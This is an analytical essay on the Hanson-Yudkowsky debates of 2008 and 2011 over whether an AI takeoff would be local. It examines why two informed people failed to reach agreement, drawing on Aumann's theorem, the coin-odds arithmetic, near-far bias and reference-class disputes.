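The cases show that a rule of always moving towards the other person is wrong. But they are very easy cases, and none resembles a dispute between two well-informed friends over the future of AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not fully explain where the modesty argument fails. He wrote that he would use his own discretion, even knowing that it might be biased in his favour, because being modest every time seemed much worse.

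### The exchange under the post

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked the other side what procedure the philosopher Peter van Inwagen should have followed instead of continuing to disagree with David Lewis, whom he regarded as at least his equal. Yudkowsky said he would follow the modest procedure himself "with a perceived equal", but had doubts about it when the dispute was about who was more rational.

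Hanson declined to supply an algorithm and denied that he needed one. If someone gives a claim a 30% chance and its opposite a 90% chance, you can tell him this is a mistake without knowing the right figures, because the two must add up to 100%. You might suggest scaling them down to 25% and 75% to show that a reasonable option exists. Hanson offered "move to a middle belief" for the same reason.

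The comparison holds better for a pair of people than for either one alone. Cowen and Hanson note that a group whose members offer different odds will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose the group money. In November 2008, Hanson put the chance of a sudden local takeoff at 1% and Yudkowsky put it at 10%. At those odds, Hanson would sell for one cent a ticket that pays a dollar if the takeoff happens, and Yudkowsky would buy it for ten cents. A dealer who bought from one and sold to the other would make nine cents whatever happened. The two men together are sure to lose, like a person whose probabilities add up to 120%. But one of them will come out ahead, and each can say that he expects to be that one. Hanson's analogy therefore proves that something is wrong between them, but it gives neither man a reason to think that the fault is his.

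His other reply was harder to answer. He granted that cases like the creationist and the phone company might exist, but asked how you can tell that you are in one. The mere impression that you are is "a very unreliable indicator", he wrote, because people are far too quick to have it. Until we find grounds to think ourselves less prone to this error than others, he argued, we should use the excuse less often than we feel inclined to.

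A reader whom Hanson addressed as Carl suggested some possible grounds. George might have had high test scores in mathematics. The Verizon staff were all reading the same screen, so agreement among five of them was little more evidence than the word of one, and admitting the mistake could have meant cutting many customers' bills by 99%. Hanson answered that Verizon is probably right in most disputes of this kind, and that we hear about the exceptions. On creationism he would go with the rough middle of expert opinion, though he called the choice of experts a "thorny issue", and that choice was even harder for AI in 2008.

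### June 2008

Five months before the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) returned in *The Rhythm of Disagreement* to the question of when he defers. He had found an error in a book by Judea Pearl, a leading researcher on causation. Pearl confirmed the error but rejected Yudkowsky's correction for reasons Yudkowsky didn't follow, and Yudkowsky took his word for it. Yudkowsky also doubted the roboticist Sebastian Thrun about a probability puzzle and turned out to be wrong. Bostrom was unconvinced by Yudkowsky's objections to an AI that would only answer questions, and Yudkowsky kept reconsidering the idea because Bostrom had been right before. But learning that Aumann was an Orthodox Jew did not make Yudkowsky rethink religion at all.

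He drew a few rules of thumb from this, though he said he had no fixed rule. He thought people should be slower to disagree with a large majority than with a small one, and slower outside their own field than inside it. They should also pay attention to the arguments and never let the dispute become one about status.

Hanson said it looked "tribal" that when people contradicted Yudkowsky's core beliefs, he lowered his opinion of them rather than changing the beliefs. Yudkowsky asked how else he could decide whom to trust than by watching how people handled other questions. He also pointed out that Hanson had explained away the views of David Cutler, a more expert health economist, as wishful thinking. Hanson accepted that both men's disagreements could be read as rational or as tribal, and said that telling which would take closer examination.

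Finney pointed out in the same thread that in most of the cases on the list, Yudkowsky had read or heard an opinion and rejected it, and the other person never replied. The theorems rule out only disagreements that persist after two people have answered each other, so these cases don't violate them. Bostrom then proposed Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over the future of AI as a case study, to continue until they agreed, or at least agreed on exactly what divided them and how each justified continuing to disagree. Yudkowsky liked the idea but wanted to write more groundwork first.

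In a follow-up post, "Principles of Disagreement", Yudkowsky wrote that when someone disagrees with him, he asks how likely it is that the person knows something he doesn't. He does not go on to ask how far the other person has already allowed for what he might know, because he had never seen such reasoning prove useful. He also imagined going into a room with Hanson and staying until they had the same opinion about the future of AI, but he couldn't promise to do it: "I trust Robin but I don't trust him THAT MUCH." He would have tried it with Michael Vassar, who he thought understood what was at stake in making someone change their mind wrongly.

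The post ends with the only practical use of an "Aumann-inspired" method that Yudkowsky had ever seen. He and Bostrom had shared a taxi and found an extra $20 in the fare money. Bostrom put the chance that it was his at 15%, and Yudkowsky put the chance that it was his own at 20%, so they split the money in that ratio, with $8.57 for Bostrom and $11.43 for Yudkowsky. Hanson had recommended this rescaling in 2006, and it worked because neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom doubted the other's honesty or cared much about the result.

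### Their positions in November 2008

Both men had stated these views publicly before they debated AI. Neither had a way to determine which of them was the better judge of the subject.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Can ideal Bayesians with a common prior knowingly go on disagreeing? | No | No |
| What does a lasting disagreement between two people show? | Usually that at least one is deceiving himself, and each should suspect himself | That something is very wrong, possibly only with the other person |
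| Do different priors excuse it? | Only if you can believe that the process behind your prior tracked the truth better | Someone who can see that he is right need not treat the two sides as symmetrical |
| What entitles you to stand firm? | Evidence that the other person is more self-deceived than you are | Being better informed or a better thinker on the question |
| What should you do when arguments run out? | Consider a middle position; there is no exact recipe | Move towards a perceived equal, and otherwise use your own judgment |
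| Would you promise in advance to reach agreement? | He proposed a joint test for self-deception in 2001 | Not with Hanson |

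## How did the 2008 exchange end, and how did each explain the deadlock?

Three weeks into the debate, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* and the comments under it, Yudkowsky was still explaining what he meant by "recursion". His case for a foom rested on this feedback loop, in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. He told Hanson that recursion was a matter of degree, which depended on whether giving a company such as Intel far more or far less computing power would change its rate of progress tremendously or only fractionally. Hanson replied that he didn't know where Yudkowsky drew the line between "tremendous" and "fractional". The debate ended within about a week. Neither man had revised his probability in print, and both had started to write about why they disagreed.

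### The closing posts

On 6 December, Yudkowsky posted *Is That Your True Rejection?*, which was about disagreement itself. Hanson argued the same day that AI developers would settle on shared standards and trade improvements, as the makers of other technologies had, so developers who worked alone would fall behind. On 7 December he opened *Wrapping Up* by saying that the discussion had taken more time than he had planned or could spare. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that he too felt "burned on this conversation" and doubted they would finish it, though he owed readers at least two more posts on what he had learned.

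They kept going for three more days. On 9 December Yudkowsky described how he checks his own forecasts, while Hanson defended economists' models and then, in *Two Visions Of Heritage*, contrasted their views of history. On 10 December Yudkowsky published *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, and Hanson published *What Core Argument?*. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, on 11 December, listed his positions without arguing for them. He disliked writing it, but he thought they had to get his positions straight before they could discuss his reasons. So after a month of debate, he still believed that Hanson didn't know what Yudkowsky was claiming.

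In a last post on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do to avoid taking over the world if somebody gave him unlimited power. By then they were no longer discussing the probability of a local takeoff.

### What each man conceded

By a generous count, Hanson and Yudkowsky made four concessions or corrections between 6 and 11 December, in the posts and the selected comments that the eBook reprints.

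| Date | Who | What he accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December | Hanson | Babies' brains do roughly follow some implications of Bayes' rule, which he had just said they lack |
| 8 December | Yudkowsky | Hanson had a "strong point" in distrusting abstractions that nobody has tested against experience |
| 8 December | Yudkowsky | He had misstated Hanson's forecast, in which the economy doubles every week to month and not every six months |
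| 9 December | Yudkowsky | AIs resemble the agents in economic models more closely than people do |

None of these is directly about whether one project would leave all the others behind. The clarifications outnumbered them, and some mattered more.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing in the final week after a misunderstanding about the word "info". In the comments on his post of 6 December, Hanson said that a human baby has a good "architecture", meaning the basic design of its mind, and also a lot of genetically encoded "info" about which patterns to expect. Yudkowsky answered that this was much like his own picture of an AI, only with substantially less built in. Hanson then explained that by "info" he meant anything inside a mind that helps it direct its attention well, not facts such as the name of the capital of France. He agreed that programmers should build in what they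 cleanly could, but he thought this wouldn't get them far, and that the machine would have to inherit "big chunks" of what humanity had accumulated. They were now disagreeing about how much "info" an AI would need to start with, rather than about what kind of thing a mind is, but neither of them followed this up.

They also discovered that they had been measuring growth differently. On 10 December, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which an AI's ability grows within about a week by more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings", which would be a doubling every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some number of years of work, then improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it could build nanotechnology (machinery assembled at the scale of molecules), and improve further after that.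 Hanson explained that he was counting total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so anything able to take it over must be about ten billion times more capable than one person.

The next day Yudkowsky added that his core argument didn't require a foom in one week, and that two years would do. Spread over two years, Hanson's sixty doublings come about twelve days apart. Hanson himself thought the world economy might one day double every week to month. The comparison is rough, because Yudkowsky hadn't accepted the figure of sixty, but it suggests that the growth rate no longer divided them. They disagreed about whether such growth could happen in one place. Hanson remarked that if people noticed a two-year foom after one year, they might have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two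 years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

This was the nearest either man came to changing his claim. Two days earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that fooms would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, because the range in between is narrow on a scale from the shortest time known to physics to the age of the universe. He called this a naive version of the argument. A two-year foom falls inside that range. A foom within two years is also at least as probable as one within a week, so if Hanson's 1% referred to the one-week version, he had some reason to give the two-year version a higher figure, but he gave no new figure.

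Other clarifications didn't change either man's position. Yudkowsky said he had never denied that improvements to a mind eventually yield diminishing returns. He denied only that this happens before the human level. His evidence was that human thinking has many visible flaws, so a designer could surpass it just by correcting them. Hanson didn't see how this followed. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

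Hanson and Yudkowsky also found a new disagreement in the last week. Yudkowsky thought that even if no single AI got ahead of the rest, the AIs could easily agree to exclude slow, unproductive humans from their legal system. Hanson said this contradicted what most economists believe about cooperation, because the AIs would need those same legal institutions to keep the peace with one another. So even if the two had agreed about local takeoff, they might still have disagreed about how worried to be.

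### The referee

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post of 8 December, the two men came close to asking a third party to settle their dispute. Yudkowsky had proposed a simple growth model, and he asked whether Hanson really rejected it because specialists hadn't vetted it. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers was no better tested. Hanson replied that most of the blog's readers couldn't evaluate this, and that the thousands of specialists who had spent decades checking growth models were in the best position to judge.

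Yudkowsky suggested asking James Miller, who had written one of the guest posts. Hanson wasn't sure that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed Garrett Jones, a colleague who specialised in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether Hanson had already discussed the question with Jones. He said that he himself didn't cite the researcher Peter Cheeseman in support of one of his views because he had "explicitly contaminated" Cheeseman on some points. Hanson answered that Jones had seen and liked his growth paper, but that they had never talked about Yudkowsky's concepts. He had once sent Jones a link to one of Yudkowsky's posts, and said he would email Yudkowsky Jones's reply. Yudkowsky wrote, "Email reply looks fine", which might mean that he had read it or only that email would suit him.

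The eBook contains no verdict from Jones, and neither man cited one in later posts. A verdict might not have helped much, because Jones would have been judging which parts of two growth models economists regard as well tested, not how likely a local takeoff was. Yudkowsky had also said he wouldn't necessarily trust such specialists, because all their professional experience concerned human beings. Hanson had called the choice of experts a thorny issue two years earlier, and here the two men couldn't agree on what made someone an expert.

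### The size of the gap

The estimates of 18 November therefore had not changed by the end. Hanson's was under 1%, and he read Yudkowsky's as over 10%. Moving from 1% to 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 11.

That is less evidence than it sounds. Suppose a coin is either normal or has heads on both sides. Each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that it is two-headed, so three heads in a row multiply the odds by 8 and four multiply them by 16. Hanson would have needed evidence stronger than three heads but weaker than four. If both men had moved the same distance in terms of odds, they would have met at about 3%, and each would have needed a ratio of only 3.3, which is less than two heads in a row. Hanson would have needed more evidence if Yudkowsky's "likely" meant at least an even chance of a local takeoff. Moving from 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99, or between six and seven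 heads.

Another person's opinion can be evidence this strong. If careful people who have studied a question for years believe a claim 3.3 times as often when it is true as when it is false, then learning that one of them believes it should multiply the odds of the claim by 3.3. Each man either had allowed for the other's opinion before forming his estimate or gave it very little weight.

Hanson's own theorem offers a test, under which people with a common prior cannot publicly foresee whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. If Hanson announces a 1% chance of a local takeoff, the best public forecast of Yudkowsky's next estimate should average 1%. Yudkowsky could then answer 10% at most one time in ten, and only if he answered zero the other nine times. If Yudkowsky announces 10%, the forecast of Hanson's next estimate should average 10%. Hanson could then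 stay at 1% ten times out of eleven, but only if he became certain of a local takeoff the eleventh time.

Yudkowsky wrote on 8 December 2008 that he "just can't make [himself] believe" in the future Hanson described. Any reader of the blog could foresee that Yudkowsky's estimates would stay above Hanson's. This pattern doesn't fit the theorem, but a single debate can't strictly refute it, because the theorem concerns averages and the two men never exchanged numerical predictions. Still, each stayed on his own side through a month of posts and replies, which is hard to attribute to chance.

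Their methods help to explain the deadlock. On 9 December, Yudkowsky set out the tests he applies to his own forecasts. He asks what he thinks he knows and why he thinks he knows it. He also asks how worried he is that he will have to write an excuse if the forecast fails, and how indignant he would feel if nature answered his clever analysis with "So what?" In each test he examines his own mind, and he could pass them all without noticing that a well-informed colleague thought the claim ten times less likely.

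Hanson came closer than Yudkowsky to treating the other's belief as evidence. At the end of *Wrapping Up* he asked what Yudkowsky knew that the rest of them didn't, why he couldn't tell them, and what else could explain his "confidence and passion". These are the questions the agreement theorems raise. But Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to put what he knew into words, and he never said how much weight he would give Yudkowsky's confidence if Yudkowsky couldn't.

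### Yudkowsky on hidden reasons

Yudkowsky's first explanation was that people often don't know or can't say why they believe what they do. On 5 December, Hanson had told him that avoiding standard credentials was about the worst way to convince a wide audience. The next day, in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky discussed people who dismissed his ideas on the grounds that he had no PhD. He doubted that this was their real reason. They didn't raise it when he wrote about human rationality, and he thought that if he had a PhD they would ask for a professorship instead. He cited Eric Drexler, who spent six years answering demands for technical detail about nanotechnology and earned a doctorate. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, this did not change the critics' minds.

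He then applied the idea to disputes between rational people. If two of them still disagree after their first exchange, he wrote, they should expect the real sources of the disagreement to be hard to communicate or hard to expose. He listed nine possibilities:

- scientific or mathematical knowledge that is sound but uncommon
- long "inferential distances", where a conclusion lies many steps of argument away from anything the listener already accepts
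- intuitions that are hard to put into words
- the outlook of a profession, which may have good reasons for it
- patterns that someone has learned to recognise from experience
- sheer habits of thought
- an emotional commitment to a conclusion
- fear that a past mistake will come to light
- deep self-deception for the sake of pride or some other benefit

Yudkowsky proposed that each side could openly ask whether the other's argument was his real reason for disagreeing, or if the disagreement came from an intuition or a professional outlook. He thought each should leave the more embarrassing possibilities to the other's conscience, because in his experience public psychoanalysis made conversations degenerate very fast. Hanson objected that there needn't be one true reason, since many factors can combine to produce an estimate, and whether people with PhDs have reviewed a claim can reasonably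 be one of them.

The list plausibly explains why arguments fail to persuade, but it does less to explain why estimates stay apart. Aumann's theorem doesn't require anybody to communicate evidence. If Yudkowsky had a sound intuition that he couldn't put into words, Hanson could still take it into account through Yudkowsky's probability, provided he trusted Yudkowsky to have weighed it properly. The first five items, and perhaps the habits of thought, are therefore reasons to give the other person's estimate more weight, while the last three are reasons to give it less. Hanson and Yudkowsky couldn't tell which of these they were dealing with, and they mostly traded arguments, which are a poor way to convey reasons that are hard to put into words.

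### Yudkowsky on black boxes

Two days later, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky tried to apply this to himself. He had worn himself out on his daily walk asking why he believed that much of the AI problem would reduce to a few large insights, trying either to find his reasons or to make himself doubt enough to think again. He thought that nobody else could do this for him or for Hanson.

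Yudkowsky still offered a guess about Hanson, whose forecasts he described as full of "opaque agents", little black boxes that behave like human beings but cost less to make. This seemed to him an economist's way of thinking. People in his own field looked inside the box, where one could enlarge the brain, redesign its software or run it thousands of times faster. He admitted to the opposite habit of seldom thinking about more than one box at a time. He also suspected that emotion influenced Hanson, who had described building a friendly AI as "total war" and the result as a god to rule everyone. He allowed that people could equally suspect him of being unwilling to accept Hanson's future.

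Hanson first replied in the comments that he had in fact discussed communities of faster ems, and that any model of minds usable for forecasting must leave out detail. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* he added that economists usually hear the opposite complaint, that their models contain too little humanity. By default, economists model agents who live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, much as physicists begin with frictionless surfaces. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are people or AIs. He thought the important question was which omissions would mislead us most.

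Yudkowsky answered that the model left out AIs' ability to expand and redesign their own brains. Hanson replied that the model already included this, among the parts of minds that AIs might buy and sell, and that how easily anyone could improve those parts "is exactly the debate we've been having". Yudkowsky's diagnosis that an economist's habits were misleading Hanson depended on whether the inside of the box mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought. That was the original dispute, so the diagnosis couldn't settle it.

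### The coin

*The Mechanics of Disagreement* contains Yudkowsky's most exact account of how two people who both know the theorems can reach a deadlock. His example is a fair coin that someone has already tossed. Before any evidence, the odds of heads are 1:1. You have seen evidence that favours heads by 4:1, so you tell another person that the probability of heads is 80%. The other person replies that he now puts it at 25%, or odds of 1:3.

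Suppose he trusts you completely and has independent evidence of his own. Then his 25% already includes your 4:1. To get from 4:1 to 1:3, he must have seen evidence of 1:12, since 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. If you trust him in turn, you should adopt his 25%.

Suppose he thinks you overrate your evidence. Say your arguments seemed worth 40:1, and you cut this to 4:1 because you know you make mistakes, but he thinks you should have cut it to 2:1. His own evidence is then weaker than it first appeared, because he needs only 1:6 to get from 2:1 to 1:3. If you are sure your 4:1 was right, you should combine it with his 1:6, which gives odds of 4:6, or a probability of 40%.

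Yudkowsky gives 57% instead, in both the blog post and the eBook. He doesn't show the calculation, but multiplying your 4:1 by 1:3, the odds for the other person's final answer of 25%, gives 57%. This counts your evidence twice, because the other person had already included it in that answer, at the reduced value of 2:1.

The slip doesn't affect the main point. You are now at 40% and he is at 25%, and neither of you is hiding anything about the coin. Your odds (2:3) are twice his (1:3), and your estimate of your evidence (4:1) is also twice his, so the remaining disagreement is entirely about how far he should trust you. Hanson's result about imperfect reasoners, that they can't blame a lasting disagreement on differing information, supports a similar conclusion.

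The same arithmetic shows that a little distrust would be enough to produce the gap between the two men. If they had pooled everything they knew about AI, but each had marked down the other's evidence by a factor of 3.3, their odds would still differ by a factor of about 11 (3.3 × 3.3).

In theory, people could settle this too by comparing how reliable each of them is, but Yudkowsky thought that in practice they can't. You know more than anyone else about how you reached your opinion, but you also have the most reason to overrate it, and the other person will weigh those facts differently than you do. Once the argument reaches this level, he wrote, it "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". So people go back to arguing about the subject, and at most they try to show that they have already taken the other person's arguments into account.

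Yudkowsky allowed that someone might still justify holding out if the other person's arguments were clearly wrong, if the other person had clearly failed to take opposing arguments into account, or if the other person was clearly biased in how much they trusted themselves. He warned that creationists use all of these justifications against scientists, and he included the word "clearly" because a fault that outsiders can't see is probably not one to be confident about. An outside judge might have helped the two men meet that standard, but neither cited a verdict from Jones.

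Hanson replied to the post in a single comment in the eBook. Suppose Yudkowsky holds out only when he can clearly see one of these faults in Hanson, and Hanson knows this. Then Hanson should infer from Yudkowsky's refusal to move that he himself probably has such a fault, and back down. If he doesn't, he must not believe that Yudkowsky is so careful. So anyone who relies on the three justifications also assumes that the other person doesn't trust him to use them properly. Probably neither man trusted the other to do so, so the assumption could not show which of them should give way.

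Hal Finney asked in the blog's comments what would happen if two people had to resolve a dispute by taking turns stating their probabilities, without giving arguments. Hanson and Yudkowsky never tried this on the question of local takeoff.

### Hanson on missing evidence

Hanson's simpler explanation during the debate was that Yudkowsky hadn't given him enough reason to change his mind. In *Wrapping Up* he traced the dispute to how powerful a mind's architecture is compared with its content (the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it holds), and how quickly researchers could find new insights about architecture. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together multiply it by about a million, still nowhere near enough for one machine to overtake the world. He saw AI research as endless variations on a few recycled designs.

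Hanson was blunter in *What Core Argument?*, where he wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but "there's just not much there". He said the growth Yudkowsky imagined was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would estimate, and beyond what the usual historical comparisons suggest. He cited no survey of either group. He also said he had "yet to comprehend" Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees, whose brains differ only slightly from human brains although humans can do vastly more.

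This is a reasonable ground for not being persuaded by an argument, but a weaker one for ignoring the person who makes it. If Hanson couldn't follow the argument about chimpanzees, he couldn't judge it on its merits, and his main remaining evidence was that it had convinced Yudkowsky. He could still have discounted that evidence heavily, because so many specialists seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky, but he didn't explain how heavily or why.

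Hanson suggested that the scenario might attract Yudkowsky because it was "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes". It made people who produce deep insights far more valuable than they had ever been, he wrote. In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, he described his own view as a dry account in which competition slowly adds to what each generation inherits, and Yudkowsky's as a grand saga in which a few geniuses make a god and the fate of the universe depends on their wisdom. He asked how anyone could begin to compare the two.

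Yudkowsky answered that the description didn't represent his views "even poorly". Hanson replied that he was taking seriously Yudkowsky's suggestion to look deeper for the core of the disagreement, and offered to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out. In his post of 15 December, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson presumably stressed the drama because he saw it as a main source of bias. In the story Yudkowsky told himself, the danger came from his own mistakes, and a final battle between good and evil would have been trivial by comparison. Their attempt to find the cause of the disagreement had become a disagreement about Yudkowsky's motives, and he had predicted that such attempts would end in roughly this way.

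### Hanson on near and far

A month after the debate, Hanson published a general theory of why people disagree in *Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias*, posted on 14 January 2009. He drew on a review in *Science* by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who held that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially remote, or unlikely to happen. Hanson (2009) called this the basis of "my best account of disagreement".

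We explain our own opinions, which are near to us, by the detailed arguments and evidence that led to them, but we explain other people's opinions, which are far away, by broad traits such as background, interests and biases. Hanson gives the example of an educated person who argues for the value of education against someone who has little of it. The educated person readily believes that his opponent is disparaging education because he lacks it, but finds it much less plausible that he himself is praising it because he has it. We know in the abstract that we have biases too, but we assume that we have already corrected for them when we have not.

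The closing posts of the debate fit the theory in Hanson's post well. Yudkowsky attributed Hanson's view to the habits of economists, and Hanson attributed Yudkowsky's to the appeal of genius, while each presented his own view as the result of evidence. Yudkowsky at least mentioned the habits of his own profession, but he didn't lower his estimate because of them. Hanson's post doesn't mention the debate, though, and its theory would fit almost any long argument. It can explain why both men kept their positions, but not which of them should have changed his.

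Hanson had already applied the same psychology to thinking about the distant future. On 26 November 2008, during the debate, he wrote that people thinking about it tend to be overconfident and to rely too much on theories. He added that they seem primed to expect a global conflict with an alien enemy and to neglect the prospect of "trillions of quirky future creatures" who mostly get along. He named nobody, though the description resembles the contrast he drew two weeks later between Yudkowsky's vision and his own. He also admitted that being biased towards seeing something doesn't prove that it isn't there.

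In the comments on the January post, Yudkowsky did not object to the theory as an explanation of why people give too little weight to one another's estimates. He added that the original difference must still start somewhere, and that disagreements should last longest when people can't easily communicate the sources of their beliefs. This was close to the explanation he had given on 6 December, and the two men had come closer to agreeing about why people disagree than they ever did about AI.

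Hanson revised the theory the following year. In *Others' Views Are Detail*, Hanson (2010) discussed four experiments on attitudes to organ donation, euthanasia, illegal immigration and universal health care. A stranger's opinion influenced participants when they thought about an issue concretely, but when they thought about it abstractly, they kept to the values they had reported earlier. Hanson tentatively suggested that people treat others' opinions as a small detail, so they listen to them on small matters and ignore them on large ones. If he was right, people should be least likely to defer to each other on topics as large as the future of the world. But the experiments tested how strangers influence political attitudes, while Hanson and Yudkowsky were colleagues who disagreed about a matter of fact.

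## What happened when they came back to the question, and what did each say about the failure?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom in person on 29 June 2011, at a private Jane Street Capital event. The LessWrong Wiki gives the date as 30 June, but Hanson wrote on Sunday 3 July that the debate was on the Wednesday, which was the 29th. According to the transcript in the eBook, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky had forgotten the motion's exact wording and Hanson had to reconstruct it, although the moderator said there had been "a whole debate" to settle it. In Hanson's later wording, the motion was that whoever first set off an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

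This was a weaker claim than the one they had debated in 2008. Hanson told the audience that Edinburgh gained some advantage from being at the start of the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world. He said farming spread about half through the first farmers taking territory and half through neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. A first mover in AI could do much better than that without leaving everyone else behind, so a listener could vote for the motion and still think a local takeoff very unlikely.

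### The embarrassing part

After the opening statements, Yudkowsky told the audience that he and Hanson both knew Aumann's theorem and were "supposed to have agreed by now", but hadn't. "It's really quite embarrassing", he said, and immediately asked whether the next big change would look more like the rise of human intelligence or more like the Industrial Revolution.

When his turn came, Hanson suggested backing up to explain some terminology. He never responded to the remark during the debate, and he didn't mention the theorem in *Debating Yudkowsky*, his post about the debate. His silence is odd, since he had co-written a paper calling typical disagreements dishonest, though the audience had come to hear about AI.

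Hanson began by granting that Yudkowsky had "a chance" of being right, that somebody ought to work on the problem, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He said he disputed only the probability. Neither man gave a number for it.

### What they conceded at Jane Street

Most of the argument was about architecture, the basic design of a mind, versus content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it holds. Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causation, "definitely not one" and not a thousand. Hanson compared a mind to New York. He said few people would move to a better-designed city built in the desert, because lots of people doing lots of particular things make a city good. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

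They made more progress on whether a takeoff would be local. An audience member asked whether someone could take over the world with a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future. Hanson had "no doubt of that", and thought an object the size of a mobile phone would probably be enough. So he accepted that such a powerful object could exist, and doubted only that one group would get it far ahead of the others. Both men also agreed that, all else being equal, a faster rise in ability is more likely to be local.

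Hanson then offered a case that he said fitted "much more of [Yudkowsky's] concerns". An emulation of a human brain is useless until the scan and the models are good enough, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when the first team succeeded, that team could run many copies before anyone else had any. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive then.

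Yudkowsky also made a partial concession. He raised an argument by Carl Shulman that a company whose ems ran 10% faster than its rivals' would soon control the whole market. Hanson answered that being a little better at one thing is rarely enough to take over everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in real life, "but only because the market is inefficient".

These concessions were more central to the dispute than anything either man had conceded in December 2008. But neither man attached probabilities to them, so it is impossible to tell whether the gap between their views had narrowed.

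Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was "sort of equivocating" between the objection that no great leap in ability was possible and the objection that many teams would make the leap together. Hanson settled on a clearer version in his post, writing that the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking. He excluded the advantages of silicon and of code that can rewrite itself, because every AI team would have them.

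Yudkowsky had relied heavily on those advantages. He told the audience that a laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and a brain at about two hundred. In his closing remarks, he argued that the first AI that really worked would have a large advantage over biological brains from the start. Whether Hanson could exclude these advantages depends on how closely the teams follow one another. If several teams reach a working AI within days of each other, the advantages cancel out. If one team gets there a year before the rest, its AI spends that year competing mainly with humans, who can't speed up or redesign their brains.

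In the post, Hanson also answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting that powerful insights remain to be found, mostly by offering other explanations for the same facts. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a single underlying mechanism. Hanson replied that this could happen because people with different talents marry each other. Yudkowsky had asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist, and Hanson replied that few animals of any kind will take orders. These replies weaken Yudkowsky's evidence but don't support Hanson's own view, for which he gave five separate reasons. One was research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.

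Another was the experience of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify itself but soon ran out of improvements. Lenat decided that it didn't know enough, so he started a new system, Cyc, and his team fed it a large stock of knowledge. Yudkowsky said at the debate that Cyc had failed to take off, and called this "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view. Hanson allowed in his post that Cyc still didn't learn fast, but suggested that it might need more content, or different content. He may have been right, but he left it unclear how much content Cyc would have to be given, without learning fast, before he changed his mind.

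### The audience votes

The moderator took a vote before and after the debate, and called it a "highly unscientific tally with a number of problems".

| | For (Yudkowsky) | Against (Hanson) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| After | 32 | 33 | 65 |

Yudkowsky's side lost thirteen votes and Hanson's lost seven. Hanson claimed a "win", in quotation marks, and added that it was probably weak evidence about him because contrarians usually win such debates. He had "won" an earlier debate against the economist Bryan Caplan in the same way, when his side rose from 10 votes to 20 and Caplan's fell from 42 to 25.

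The totals don't show how many people changed sides, and one more vote for the losing side would have tied the second count. The fall in the number of people with an opinion is more informative. If nobody left early or forgot to vote, 20 of the original 85 stopped taking a side after hearing two well-informed people disagree. "Good", Hanson said. "You should be undecided." Neither he nor Yudkowsky said he had become less sure of his own position.

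### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky already thought the argument kept stalling because of Hanson's method, the outside view. People who take the outside view forecast from a class of similar past cases, rather than from a model of the causes at work in the case at hand, which is the inside view. In his Less Wrong post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected that critics who took the outside view couldn't agree on the class, a problem he called "reference class tennis". One critic had put the intelligence explosion among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the critic said had never come true. Hanson used a different class and so made a different forecast.

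Yudkowsky was blunter in a June 2012 comment, which Hanson quoted at length the following February in *Foom Debate, Again*. Yudkowsky wrote that, for Hanson, the "one true analogy" was to the industrial and farming revolutions, and added, "I've never been able to persuade him otherwise". He said he could have a proper back-and-forth with Nick Bostrom, who disagreed with him about AIs that only answer questions, because they would imagine building a particular thing and then discuss how it would work.

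One reader replied that this was itself a way to win the game, since Yudkowsky had put the future of AI in the class of things that people reason about best by discussing the details. The reply has some merit. It is possible to take an outside view of inside views by looking at how reliable they have been, and detailed stories about new technology have often been wrong. But Yudkowsky's complaint still partly holds, because two people who discuss details can at least find out which detail they disagree about.

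Hanson said that the comment didn't describe his position well. He claimed only that past jumps in growth gave a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior", and denied that there was one true analogy. He counted three jumps, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He argued that dozens of other factors had come and gone over the same few million years without causing a sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate, so another, such as AIs' ability to redesign their own minds, probably wouldn't cause one either. He added that the gains from the three jumps had been shared more and more equally.

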